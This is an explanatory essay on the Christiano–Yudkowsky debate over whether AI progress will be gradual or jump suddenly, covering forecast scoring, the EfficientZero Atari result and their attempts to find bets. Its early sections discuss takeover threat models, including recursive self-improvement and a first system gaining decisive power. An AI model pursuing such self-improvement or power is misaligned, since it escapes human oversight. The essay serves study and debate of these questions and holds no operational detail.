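# Settling disagreements about AI progress by predicting in advance, and how long a forecast's tails should be

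## The dispute about sudden jumps in AI progress

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how smooth its progress will be, as well as how fast. Gradualists expect important AI capabilities to improve in steps close to the earlier trend, especially where many people are working on them. The jump view holds that a single advance may be worth many years of earlier progress, even in important areas. The best-known gradualist is Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The best-known defender of the jump view is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2021 the two tried to turn their disagreement into predictions. When a critic complained that Christiano's forecasts left too little room for extreme outcomes, Christiano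 replied that prediction could settle the matter quickly. Whether he was right depends on what the two disagree about and on how forecast scores are calculated.

### Where the dispute came from

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and nobody can name the day it happened. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly more intelligent in between a few hours and a few years.

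Ten years later, Christiano (2018) took up the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*, which argued for a "slow takeoff". He made the claim measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles within any single year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even the "slow" case is extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

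The dispute matters because the speed of the change affects how much warning people get. If AI transforms the economy gradually, people will see it happening before the danger peaks. They can test systems somewhat below human level, and governments can get involved, though ordinary competition will then decide much of the outcome and no single actor will be in control. If the change comes as a jump, most people may still think it is thirty years away the day before it happens. Every safety method would have to be ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever controlled the first system would have all the power over what came next. Gradual change is not obviously safer, and one commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten found it more frightening because conditions would keep changing after any plan was made.

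Gradual progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

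### What each side believes

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one, because the worse version is easier to build. That version would already be worth a great deal, so it will have changed the world before the better one arrives. Competition keeps the steps between versions small, because in a field where firms spend heavily, somebody has already tried the cheap improvements. In the chat log that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, Christiano put this as a rule of thumb. He is surprised when research yields something worth much more than was spent on it, though a factor of ten would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked well. He applied the rule to Codex, OpenAI's then-new code-writing model, and guessed that its value might rise quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double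 every year.

Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful technology has precursors, but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. He argues that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have far less than 10% of the effect. His main example is the chimpanzee, whose brain shares most of its design with the human one, though chimpanzees have come nowhere near travelling to the Moon. Natural selection can have added only a limited number of genes between the two species. He infers that small changes to the design of a mind can sometimes produce a wide range of new abilities, and that AI developers might find such a change.

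Christiano responds to the chimpanzee analogy by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building machines, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can rise sharply when somebody or something starts to optimise it. AI companies do optimise for usefulness, so they should find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky objects that this explains away the one awkward case without giving any reason to expect a smooth curve. Astral Codex Ten ended up giving the analogy little weight, which seems right, since it is a single case that both men can explain.

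Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons per old one. After 10,000 generations, a pile with a factor of 0.999 has about 0.005% of its original neutrons left, while a pile with a factor only 0.2% higher, 1.001, has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. Christiano replies that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, and that AI will be only about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them. He therefore expects a doubling time of around a year at that point, and shorter ones afterward. He argues that if some system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so before the faster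 system arrived. Astral Codex Ten points out a weakness in the nuclear comparison, which is that nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons leaking away. Any system that can keep improving itself at all is therefore already above the threshold, and the open question is how fast it improves.

Much of this dispute depends on how crowded the relevant field will be. A week later, in another conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano accepted a description of the disagreement as "innovation" against "industry". He said that new inventions start small, and that by the time they matter they have become industries with many competitors and steady returns. He allowed that the atomic bomb was closer to a sudden jump than almost anything else in history. Yudkowsky thinks the bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane are ordinary examples of how large advances arrive. Total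 spending on military research or on transport was enormous in both periods, but very little went to the exact thing that worked. A decisive AI prototype could likewise come from a thinly funded part of a trillion-dollar field.

### Hindsight and the choice of graph

At the start of their first conversation, Christiano said that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 that one could have drawn from Yudkowsky's view had been much more wrong than right. A minute later Yudkowsky, looking at the same public record, said that events in those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected.

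Go shows how this can happen between two informed people. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, which Yudkowsky considers a clear break in the trend. Such a break is called a discontinuity, meaning an advance far above the earlier trend on a stated measure, with its size expressed in years of earlier progress. Christiano tried to estimate how many years ahead of trend the advance in Go was. He first measured it in stones, the game's handicap unit, in which programs had gained about one a year since 1980. On that scale AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He attributed about 3 of those stones to extra computing power, and was willing to grant a lead of about 5 years.

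Yudkowsky objected to measuring the jump in stones instead of the more obvious Elo, the rating that chess and Go players use. He worried that somebody had chosen the scale in hindsight to make the jump look small. Christiano, a gradualist, answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he had always meant a fixed difference in Elo. He then redid the calculation. Earlier programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about 5, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered this to roughly 10 years to account for hardware and inflated ratings. He had doubled his estimate of the jump in under three hours, and he said so openly.

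The ten-year figure seems to favor Yudkowsky. Christiano did not have to count it against his own view, because gradualists expect jumps in neglected fields, and hardly anyone had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. So even after a jump has happened, the two sides can disagree about which graph to draw and whether the field was crowded enough for the jump to count as evidence against gradualism.

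The same problem arises with language models. A commenter in the discussion that Astral Codex Ten describes pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a standard body of text. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have used that graph to predict which abilities would appear at which score. On a related scale, a model at 0.95 was a laughable toy and one at 0.80 was a useful tool. Progress was gradual in perplexity but, on Gwern's account, sudden in the things people wanted the models for. Yudkowsky expects that however abruptly the world changes, somebody will afterwards find a measure that changed steadily throughout. Christiano answered that he would forecast whichever measure Yudkowsky cared about, whether jobs, revenue or benchmark scores, provided that Yudkowsky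 named it first.

Recording forecasts in advance commits both sides to a graph before they know whose view it will favor. Yudkowsky had written that people who accept gradualist arguments get "caught flat-footed" by systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano objected that nobody can be caught out by a view whose holders have made no forecasts. If Yudkowsky wanted to claim later that events had proved him right, Christiano said in Yudkowsky and Christiano, "you've got to be able to say something in advance". The forecasts have to be probabilities because neither view rules out much entirely. Christiano gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, and Yudkowsky accepts that AI may progress slowly for years before anything dramatic happens.

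### Forecasts, tails and scores

A forecast of a quantity is a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the possible outcomes. Suppose the best AI system has gained about 5 points a year on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and two forecasters predict next year's gain. Each draws a curve over a line on which gains increase from zero at the left to huge at the right. Both curves peak near 5 points, which is the middle of the forecast. The gradualist's curve is steep and falls almost to zero by 20 points. The other forecaster, who holds the jump view, draws a lower curve with a long slope to the right.

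| Gain next year | Gradualist | Jump forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 5% | 15% |
| 2 to 8 points | 85% | 60% |
| 8 to 20 points | 9% | 15% |
| Over 20 points | 1% | 10% |

The tail is the part of the probability that lies far from the middle, here the bottom row. A forecast is long-tailed if its probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, so that a gain of 40 points is not very much less likely than a gain of 20. Width is a separate matter. Somebody who spread the whole 100% evenly between 0 and 20 points would have a wide forecast with no tail beyond 20 at all. (How anyone tests whether a tail is long enough is a harder problem, and needs more than one benchmark.)

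The log score rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero, for a forecaster who was certain and right. A forecaster who gave an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. Forecasters can expect their best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

To compare two forecasters, divide the probability one gave to the outcome by the probability the other gave. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it is the amount by which an onlooker should multiply the odds that the first forecaster has the better model. A Bayes factor of two is one bit of evidence, a factor of four is two bits, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, the difference between the two log scores is the number of bits. For the invented benchmark, an ordinary year and a jump year come out like this:

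- Gain of 5 points: 0.85 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.4, or about 0.5 bits for the gradualist.
- Gain of 30 points: 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, or about 3.3 bits for the jump forecaster.

An observer who started at even odds would favour the gradualist by about 1.4 to 1 after the ordinary year. If the jump year happened instead, the odds would be 10 to 1 against the gradualist. One jump year outweighs six ordinary ones, so a single jump can erase a lead that the gradualist has built over several years.

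Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and far more at 1% than at 50%, because so few of the 1% events happen. A forecaster who knew only that the benchmark jumps in one year out of ten could say 10% every year and be perfectly calibrated, without indicating which years were more likely to have a jump. A forecaster who could tell the years apart would get a better log score.

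## The EfficientZero exchange of November 2021

In early November 2021 Yudkowsky read about a result that looked to him like the kind of jump Christiano did not expect. *EfficientZero* (Gwern, 2021) had linked to the paper on 2 November on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The next morning Yudkowsky told Christiano that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" the gradualist view as applied to present-day AI. They argued about it for three days and came back to it at the end of the month. They later published the transcript, with comments from several other researchers. Christiano's remark about long tails comes from this exchange.

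### What EfficientZero did

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) described EfficientZero, a program that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows a program 100,000 moves in each. Each move lasts four frames, so the allowance is 400,000 frames. Yudkowsky confused the two in his message and gave it as 100,000 frames. DQN, a well-known earlier Atari program, trained on 200 million frames, or about 925 hours of play, which is 500 times as much. A separate explainer, *EfficientZero*, points out that the benchmark leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

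A score of 0% on the benchmark matches random play, and 100% matches a person who has also had two hours to practice the game.

| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero, as rerun by Ye and colleagues | 56% | 23% |
| SPR (2020) | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% |
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 220% | 96% |

The mean overstates how well EfficientZero did, because two of the 26 games, Breakout and Demon Attack, supply over 40% of the total behind it. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 points and the human scored about 30, which counts as more than 1,400% on the human scale. The median is much less sensitive to such extreme scores, and it was also above 100%. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 games.

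Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on MuZero, a DeepMind program that chooses its moves by looking ahead. One part of MuZero's neural network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. MuZero uses these predictions to search a tree of move sequences, focusing on branches that look promising or that it has hardly tried. The network then learns to favor the moves the search favored.

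When data is scarce, the weak point is prediction. MuZero trains its predictions only through a few numbers, such as the reward, and in many games rewards are rare. Ye and colleagues added a much more informative training signal by also training the network to make its predicted hidden state match the one it computed from the actual next screen. This compares at least a few hundred numbers at every step. Without this signal, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 194% to 88% and its median from 109% to 34%.

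EfficientZero made two other changes, and dropping either one cut the mean to just under 150%. First, it predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. Second, because a program short of data has to keep learning from games it played when it was worse, EfficientZero uses fewer steps from older games and reruns its search from the point where those steps end.

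SPR, which a small academic group published in 2020, already trained its network to predict hidden states. But it had no tree search and picked moves by directly estimating the value of each available move. Christiano summarized EfficientZero as combining MuZero's search with SPR's better prediction.

### Higher scores or fewer frames

Yudkowsky thought the result mattered because he saw MuZero as the central model of the time for approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, was less impressed. The paper's first figure showed EfficientZero as 170% and 180% better than the previous best, which Shah first read as 1.7 and 1.8 times as good. He then corrected this to 2.7 and 2.8 times, which he called a bigger deal but still not crazy.

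Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores was the wrong measure. If an old program scores 70% and a new one scores 194% on the same data, those scores don't show how much more data the old program would need to catch up. It might need three times as much, or it might have stopped improving and never reach 194%. He wanted a statement such as "the previous best would have needed ten times the samples". Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. Shah warned that Atari programs often hit a plateau, which makes the comparison noisy. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who answered that the team had not measured this systematically because the runs would cost too much.

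The only remaining estimate came from Gwern. After the same amount of play, MuZero had reached about 50% of the human score and EfficientZero about 190%. If MuZero had kept improving linearly, it would have needed 3.8 times as many frames, or roughly 4x, to match EfficientZero. Everybody then argued from this figure, though it is just the ratio of the two scores and so has the defect Yudkowsky had just described. Learning usually slows down, so the true multiple was probably higher. Christiano also suspected it was higher, and said that a gain above 4x would be "at least possibly surprising".

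On the morning of 4 November, Christiano compared EfficientZero's 4x gain with the steps before it. He guessed that MuZero had been about a 2x improvement on the best method of a year earlier, and that this method had been perhaps a 4x improvement on the one before. He did not find progress of 4x, 2x and 4x in successive years mind-blowing. His numbers make EfficientZero a very small discontinuity when measured in years of earlier progress, the unit the two had used for Go. The earlier steps multiply to 8x in two years. At that rate a further 4x takes 16 months, so achieving it in 12 puts EfficientZero four months ahead of schedule. A 100x gain in the same time would have been more than three years ahead. These figures depend on Christiano's guesses about the earlier steps, which nobody had measured.

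He also objected that Yudkowsky should have compared EfficientZero with SPR, the previous record holder, rather than with MuZero, which did not hold the record on this benchmark even when it came out. He added that combining the two earlier methods would have beaten the record by a significant margin, even if the combination did no better than the methods did separately. In the per-game scores that Ye and colleagues published, taking the better of MuZero and SPR in each game gives a mean of about 91% and a median of about 48%, against SPR's 70% and 42%. That would have beaten the record, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the rise in the mean and a tenth of the rise in the median. Most of the gain came from the methods working together, or from the two smaller changes.

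Christiano also went through the games one at a time, and counted about 8 with gains that were both large and well above the earlier trend. He guessed that the team had thought hard about a few games that strongly affect the averages. His count looks low, because the published table shows the same pattern in at least two games he didn't list, Demon Attack and Assault. He did say that "only 8 games" was not an argument against big progress.

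### "Long enough tails"

In the same messages, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated his view as ruling outcomes out, when it is a set of probabilities. He summarized it in two rules of thumb. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised by a giant jump and doesn't expect jumps to account for most of the progress. And if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He said these rules describe what typically happens, so they are also his guess about what will happen with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

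Christiano then wrote that perhaps Yudkowsky thought these rules were not even good general predictions, and that Christiano's distributions lacked long enough tails. In that case, "it seems we can settle it quickly by prediction." The objection was Christiano's guess at what Yudkowsky might be thinking, and Yudkowsky did not take it up in those terms, but it fairly describes what divided them that morning. Yudkowsky had found an outcome far from the middle of what he took to be Christiano's forecast, and Christiano answered that he had given that outcome a modest probability.

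He then explained why one such outcome proves little. He never gives a 4x jump in a year zero probability. He considers it less likely the slower earlier progress has been and the more people have already tried to improve that particular measure, and more likely if the new project is large and well aimed. If he gives a certain kind of jump a 10% chance, he argued, a critic who points to one that happened gains very little unless the critic had given it more than 10% without losing much probability on "the 90% of boring stuff".

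An invented critic who gives such jumps 30% shows the price. When a jump happens, the critic has given it three times Christiano's probability and gains about 1.6 bits. When nothing much happens, Christiano's 90% beats the critic's 70%, and he gains a little under 0.4 bits. The critic comes out ahead only if jumps happen in more than about 19% of cases. If they happen in 10%, as Christiano thinks, the critic is behind by about 1.7 bits after ten cases, even though one of the ten was a jump that everybody remembers. (How many cases it takes to tell such forecasters apart is a separate calculation.)

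The argument is correct, and it applies to Christiano too. He cannot get credit for the uneventful cases unless both men have made numerical forecasts of them beforehand. He had offered the previous evening to state predictions about future benchmark results. He also admitted that EfficientZero might well count against him. Later that morning he said the result was definitely evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's forecasts were just a bit more spread out than his own. Neither had written down a forecast for Atari, so they could not work out how strong that evidence was.

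Christiano's estimates depended on the background facts. If DeepMind had put as much effort into this goal in 2020 as the new team did, and failed, he might have given a new project of the same size a 10–20% chance of big progress. Without such an effort by DeepMind, he would have been much less surprised. He thought jumps like this one probably accounted for more than 10% of progress in the field. These estimates were reasonable, but he made them after seeing the result. They also show how much a forecast of "a jump" depends on which group of events it refers to, so forecasters have to define that group in advance.

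### The Bayes point

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he was confused. Yudkowsky had begun by comparing 100,000 frames with the 200 million on which DeepMind had trained MuZero. Karnofsky took this to mean that the improvement might be as large as 2,000x, and was presumably at least 10x. (With frames counted correctly, the maximum was 500x.) Then Gwern's figure of 4x appeared, Christiano fitted it into a series of 4x, 2x and 4x, and Yudkowsky never disputed the series. Karnofsky had expected him to say that they should find out whether the last number was 4 or 100, and that he would withdraw the claim if it was 4. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that a 4x gain refuted Christiano.

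Yudkowsky said he did not. He too had first thought the gain was 10x to 100x, and he said he should have made clear that 4x was much less of a refutation. He said a 4x gain over two years was standard software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all, though he was still not confident that 4x was right.

Karnofsky also asked what size of jump would matter. Yudkowsky answered that a 10x improvement could drive the sort of sudden takeoff he had in mind, but that he did not think the 10x was key. He thought it much more likely that some innovation would move one step of the problem from impossible to possible with a lot of computing power. In a story he was drafting, the fatal paper looked like a 20% improvement, but somebody then adapted it to make another project work, one where an AI keeps learning as it runs.

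Three weeks later, on 26 November, Christiano claimed some credit. He said that his view had made more concentrated predictions about EfficientZero than Yudkowsky's had, and he listed three that he said were confirmed almost immediately.

- The gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and much closer to earlier progress.
- DeepMind published similar results right after the discussion, so outsiders had not pulled ahead of it after all.
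- DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about this measure. Its paper on similar methods barely mentioned learning Atari from little data.

The third item had some support from inside DeepMind. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the conversation, had asked a friend there why the company had not already tried the prediction exercise, which seemed obvious to her. The friend said DeepMind had tried it before it was concerned with using less data, found that it did not help, and ignored it for a while.

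Christiano said that he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had happened. That would make sense only if Yudkowsky had given "one or none of these" a higher probability than Christiano had. Yudkowsky must then have given a lower probability to "two or three", which is what happened, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. So Christiano ought to gain some evidence for his view every time events look boring to him. If he had given "two or three" 80% and Yudkowsky had given it 50%, the Bayes factor would be 1.6 in Christiano's favor, or about 0.7 bits. Had the other outcome occurred, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.3 bits.

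Yudkowsky broadly agreed: "you win a Bayes point." He put part of his mistake down to haste. He had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for the fact that such news tends to be exaggerated and that authors choose the more exciting ways to present their papers. He also had no technical reason to doubt the jump, because his model of AI allowed for it. Christiano's model implied that the jump should not happen, and it mostly seemed not to have happened.

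He cautioned that even if progress is jerky, Christiano will win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win back more once every year or two, so people should judge the two views over a portfolio of events. Christiano agreed the next day that EfficientZero was a small update that belonged in such a portfolio, and that the size of its gain was still not obvious.

The point is also weaker because Christiano chose the three events after they had happened, and had recorded no probability for any combination of them. The closest he came was on 4 November, when he gave around a 50% chance that DeepMind shared his low opinion of the benchmark. He also said that day that the result would surprise him more if DeepMind had tried hard and failed, so he had identified in advance which facts about DeepMind would matter. This is better than pure hindsight but falls well short of the method he was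 recommending.

### What a small field excuses

As with Go, Christiano could excuse a jump because the field was small: he thought very few people were working on learning Atari from two hours of play. Richard Ngo, also in the conversation, objected that DeepMind considers both Atari and data efficiency important steps toward AGI. If progress is smooth because people work directly toward AGI, he said, then DeepMind's neglect of the problem counts against Christiano's model. Christiano answered that reaching these scores is largely a matter of learning to see from an absurdly small sample, which doesn't resemble anything people do or pay for. Shah replied that DeepMind is so large and varied that at least some people there surely disagreed. Christiano accepted that, but said it didn't show that DeepMind had put in more effort than a few academics.

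Yudkowsky then asked whether the whole view depends on AGI coming from mainstream research. Christiano said it depends on something like that. He ranked fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero, language modeling as of 2016, computer vision as of 2014, language modeling as of 2021, and computer vision as of 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these, and considered sample-efficient Atari at least a thousand times more neglected than that. Even language modeling in 2021, he estimated, was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

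This makes the Atari result nearly useless as a test of his main claim, because even a much larger jump there would not have troubled him. He said a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, provided people were quantitative about "how crowded and how big". If the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, he would be "actually for real surprised rather than 10% surprised". One such case close to transformative AI would refute his view. It can therefore be proved wrong, but mostly by events that had not yet happened in 2021 and that would matter a great deal if they did.

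Yudkowsky objected that if a jump in an unprofitable area is no evidence against Christiano, then steady progress in such areas is no evidence for him either. This would exclude most of a graph of benchmark records that Yudkowsky had earlier posted as a small point in Christiano's favor. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, and that he would prefer to make predictions (Christiano and Yudkowsky). His reply answers only half of the objection. Smooth records in small fields support his general habit of forecasting from trends, but not his claim that money makes progress smoother, which is the claim he needs for AGI.

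A commenter on the published transcript raised a further difficulty, which is how to define a "field." The Wright brothers had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After any jump, a gradualist can define the field narrowly around the idea that worked. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. In areas that matter to people, they invest in a new approach well before it overtakes the old one, so there is plenty of data by then. He accepts that an obscure technology sometimes overtakes the best existing one at an important task, but thinks such cases make up a minority of progress.

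That is a claim about frequencies, and it can be tested if somebody sets the criteria in advance. For Atari, somebody would have had to write down before November 2021 which papers counted as the field, how many people were working on them, and how large a gain would count as a jump. Christiano named the right quantities, but only after the paper came out, and nobody supplied the numbers.

Yudkowsky's position is at least as hard to test. If the decisive paper may look like a 20% improvement, graphs of benchmark scores might not show a jump when it appears, so a long run of smooth graphs is poor evidence that it isn't coming. He acknowledged that his view also makes it hard for him to predict specific events, because he thinks most of the future is unpredictable. Yet he had presented EfficientZero as a refutation, even though by his own account a 4x gain could not be one.

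### Atari scores since 2021

Several scores reported in later papers are far below EfficientZero's 194%, which gives a better idea of how unusual it was. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 93% on the same benchmark for the learning method it introduces, also called NASDAQ, and 125% for DreamerV3, a well-known program that learns by practicing inside its own model of a game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for a single model that plays all 26 games, and 114% for a rerun of an earlier program, STORM.

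Much of the difference comes from Breakout, where EfficientZero scored 414 points, DreamerV3 10 and NASDAQ 17. That game alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between EfficientZero's mean and DreamerV3's. Both later programs beat EfficientZero in several other games, including Alien, Boxing and Chopper Command.

A fairer comparison drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses this measure because a few easy games, such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, inflate the ordinary mean. It reports 84% for a strong program called BBF and 96% for an improved version. The same calculation on the per-game averages published by Ye and colleagues gives about 44% for SPR and slightly over 100% for EfficientZero. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, since the 2026 ones come from individual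 runs. Even so, EfficientZero more than doubled SPR's score on a measure that excludes its best games, and the improved BBF scored about the same as EfficientZero five years later. Each paper compares only a few programs, so another program may have scored higher since 2021. That would shorten the time for which EfficientZero went unmatched, but it would not change the size of the 2021 improvement.

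Measured against the pace from SimPLe to SPR, EfficientZero was about two years ahead on median score and about five years ahead on mean score. SimPLe appeared in March 2019, SPR in July 2020 and EfficientZero at the start of November 2021, so the gaps are about 16 months each. The median rose 27 points in the first gap and 67 in the second, while the mean rose 26 points and then 124. These estimates are weak because the trend rests on two programs and scores need not rise in a straight line. Christiano's guesses about frames had implied a much smaller lead of four months.

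Progress in 2021 does look like a jump when measured by scores. Both men preferred to measure it in frames, but their only figure for that was Gwern's straight-line guess, and Christiano's first item on 26 November depended on it. Yudkowsky probably conceded that item too easily. His Bayes point rests mainly on the two items about DeepMind, which do not depend on the size of the gain.

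## Why Christiano and Yudkowsky found so few questions to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to make predictions in advance rather than argue over results like EfficientZero afterwards. Between September 2021 and early 2022, they considered translation, self-driving cars, chip makers, romantic chatbots, mathematics and world output, looking for events on which their probabilities clearly differed. They found one clear disagreement, about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the other candidates failed for reasons that would apply to any two people who expect the same things over the next year but disagree about the eventual outcome.

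### Two people extending the same trend

Yudkowsky described his own view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly, so both views begin with ordinary progress. Both men also knew the work on superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would both predict the near future by extending straight trend lines wherever they had them. Their forecasts might therefore match until shortly before the event in dispute.

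In a published conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, suggested getting round this by betting on a basket of benchmarks. She would plot how scores rise with model size, and the two men would bet on whether more than a certain number of those trends break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected that he and Christiano would end up with the same forecast. If AI systems had been taking less and less time to get from human level to far above it, for example, he would claim that as his trend, and Christiano would answer that he follows trends too. Yudkowsky also expected any single benchmark to stay on trend at least once more, partly because researchers aim at benchmarks. He thought betting would be easier if neither could see the graph and they had only, say, the values for 2010 and 2011.

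His worry applies to the middle of the two forecasts, and Cotra's bet is mostly about the tails. Suppose two forecasters both expect each of 20 benchmarks to stay on trend, but one gives each benchmark a 5% chance of breaking upward and the other gives it 15%. If the benchmarks are independent, the first forecaster puts the chance of three or more breaks at about 8% and the second at about 60%. They disagree sharply even though they have the same best guess for every benchmark. Real benchmarks are not independent, because a new method can lift many of them at once. Both men would probably also have looked up how often such trends broke in the past, which would have pulled their percentages together.

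Christiano did not mind if he and Yudkowsky turned out to agree about everything observable before AGI. He said the situation would then be symmetrical, and Yudkowsky should stop saying that reality keeps surprising people like Christiano. This reply is sound, because if both expected the same things over the next five years, Yudkowsky can't later count those years in his favor, though he can keep his forecast of what follows them.

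### Who had to go first

Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably about AI. He suggested language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robots, translation, and which lab would be first to do something. He expected to predict better than Yudkowsky in practically any category they could specify. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to find an event on which Christiano had strong opinions. Whenever Yudkowsky tried, Christiano said the present world was too unlike the conditions he had in mind.

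In comments under their first published conversation, Yudkowsky argued that whoever finds the future more predictable should state their predictions first. He said Christiano could write up "Paul's View of the Next Five Years" and get credit if it came true, even if nobody had bet against it. Yudkowsky gave Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, some such credit for predicting those models.

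Christiano questioned the use of a list of unlikely events with only his own probabilities. If 2 of his 20 events happened, nobody would learn from that whether to listen to Yudkowsky more. He wanted both of them to give a probability for each event. Yudkowsky might give some crazy event 20% where Christiano gave it 5%, and Christiano would get a point if five such questions passed without a crazy event. With those probabilities, that result would be about 1.2 bits of evidence in Christiano's favor, while a single crazy event among the five would be about 1 bit in Yudkowsky's.

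Comparing two people's forecasts requires numbers from both, but one person's published forecasts can also be scored against a third party's. Cotra proposed looking for machine-learning questions on which Yudkowsky would defer to superforecasters and Christiano would not. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, pointed to an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky was interested but didn't commit, because superforecasters had been wrong about AlphaGo. Forecasting would also have taken him less work than he suggested, since someone who finds the future hard to predict can express that without much expertise, by writing 15% where others write 5%.

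Yudkowsky then tried working backward from the end, naming events that would make him feel he was living in the world Christiano expected. He would feel this slightly if a company spent more than $50 billion on one model, and strongly if spending on a model reached $10 trillion or ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year. He asked Christiano for a similar list. Christiano said he would start to suspect he was in Yudkowsky's world if AI could run a fully automated robot factory and hardly anybody used it, if AI could replace programmers while investment in it stayed small, or if DeepMind gave a demonstration worth ten times what it had spent on research. Most of these events would happen close to the arrival of transformative AI, so they were of little use for a bet in 2021.

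They came closest to a bet on machine translation. Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation results the next year with a tenth of the computing. Yudkowsky grew optimistic that they now had some idea of what wouldn't fit Christiano's view. But he doubted that a lab would publish the necessary data about an expensive model, and Christiano worried about which fields were crowded enough to count. They stopped for the day without writing down a bet.

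### Perplexity and the abilities people notice

Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model's predictions of the next word are. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely words. Yudkowsky took up Gwern's objection to perplexity graphs and called the gradualist argument a shell game. In his account, abilities jump, someone points to a smooth trend in an underlying measure, and people then conclude that AGI's abilities will arrive smoothly. He said that a graph of brain size over the last million years would not help him predict when humans would land on the Moon.

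A hypothetical task that needs ten correct steps in a row shows how both sides can be right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, at 90% it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Accuracy on each step improves steadily, but the model goes from useless to useful rather quickly. Somebody who knew the task took ten steps could have forecast this, but the graph of single-step accuracy alone would not have shown where usefulness would begin.

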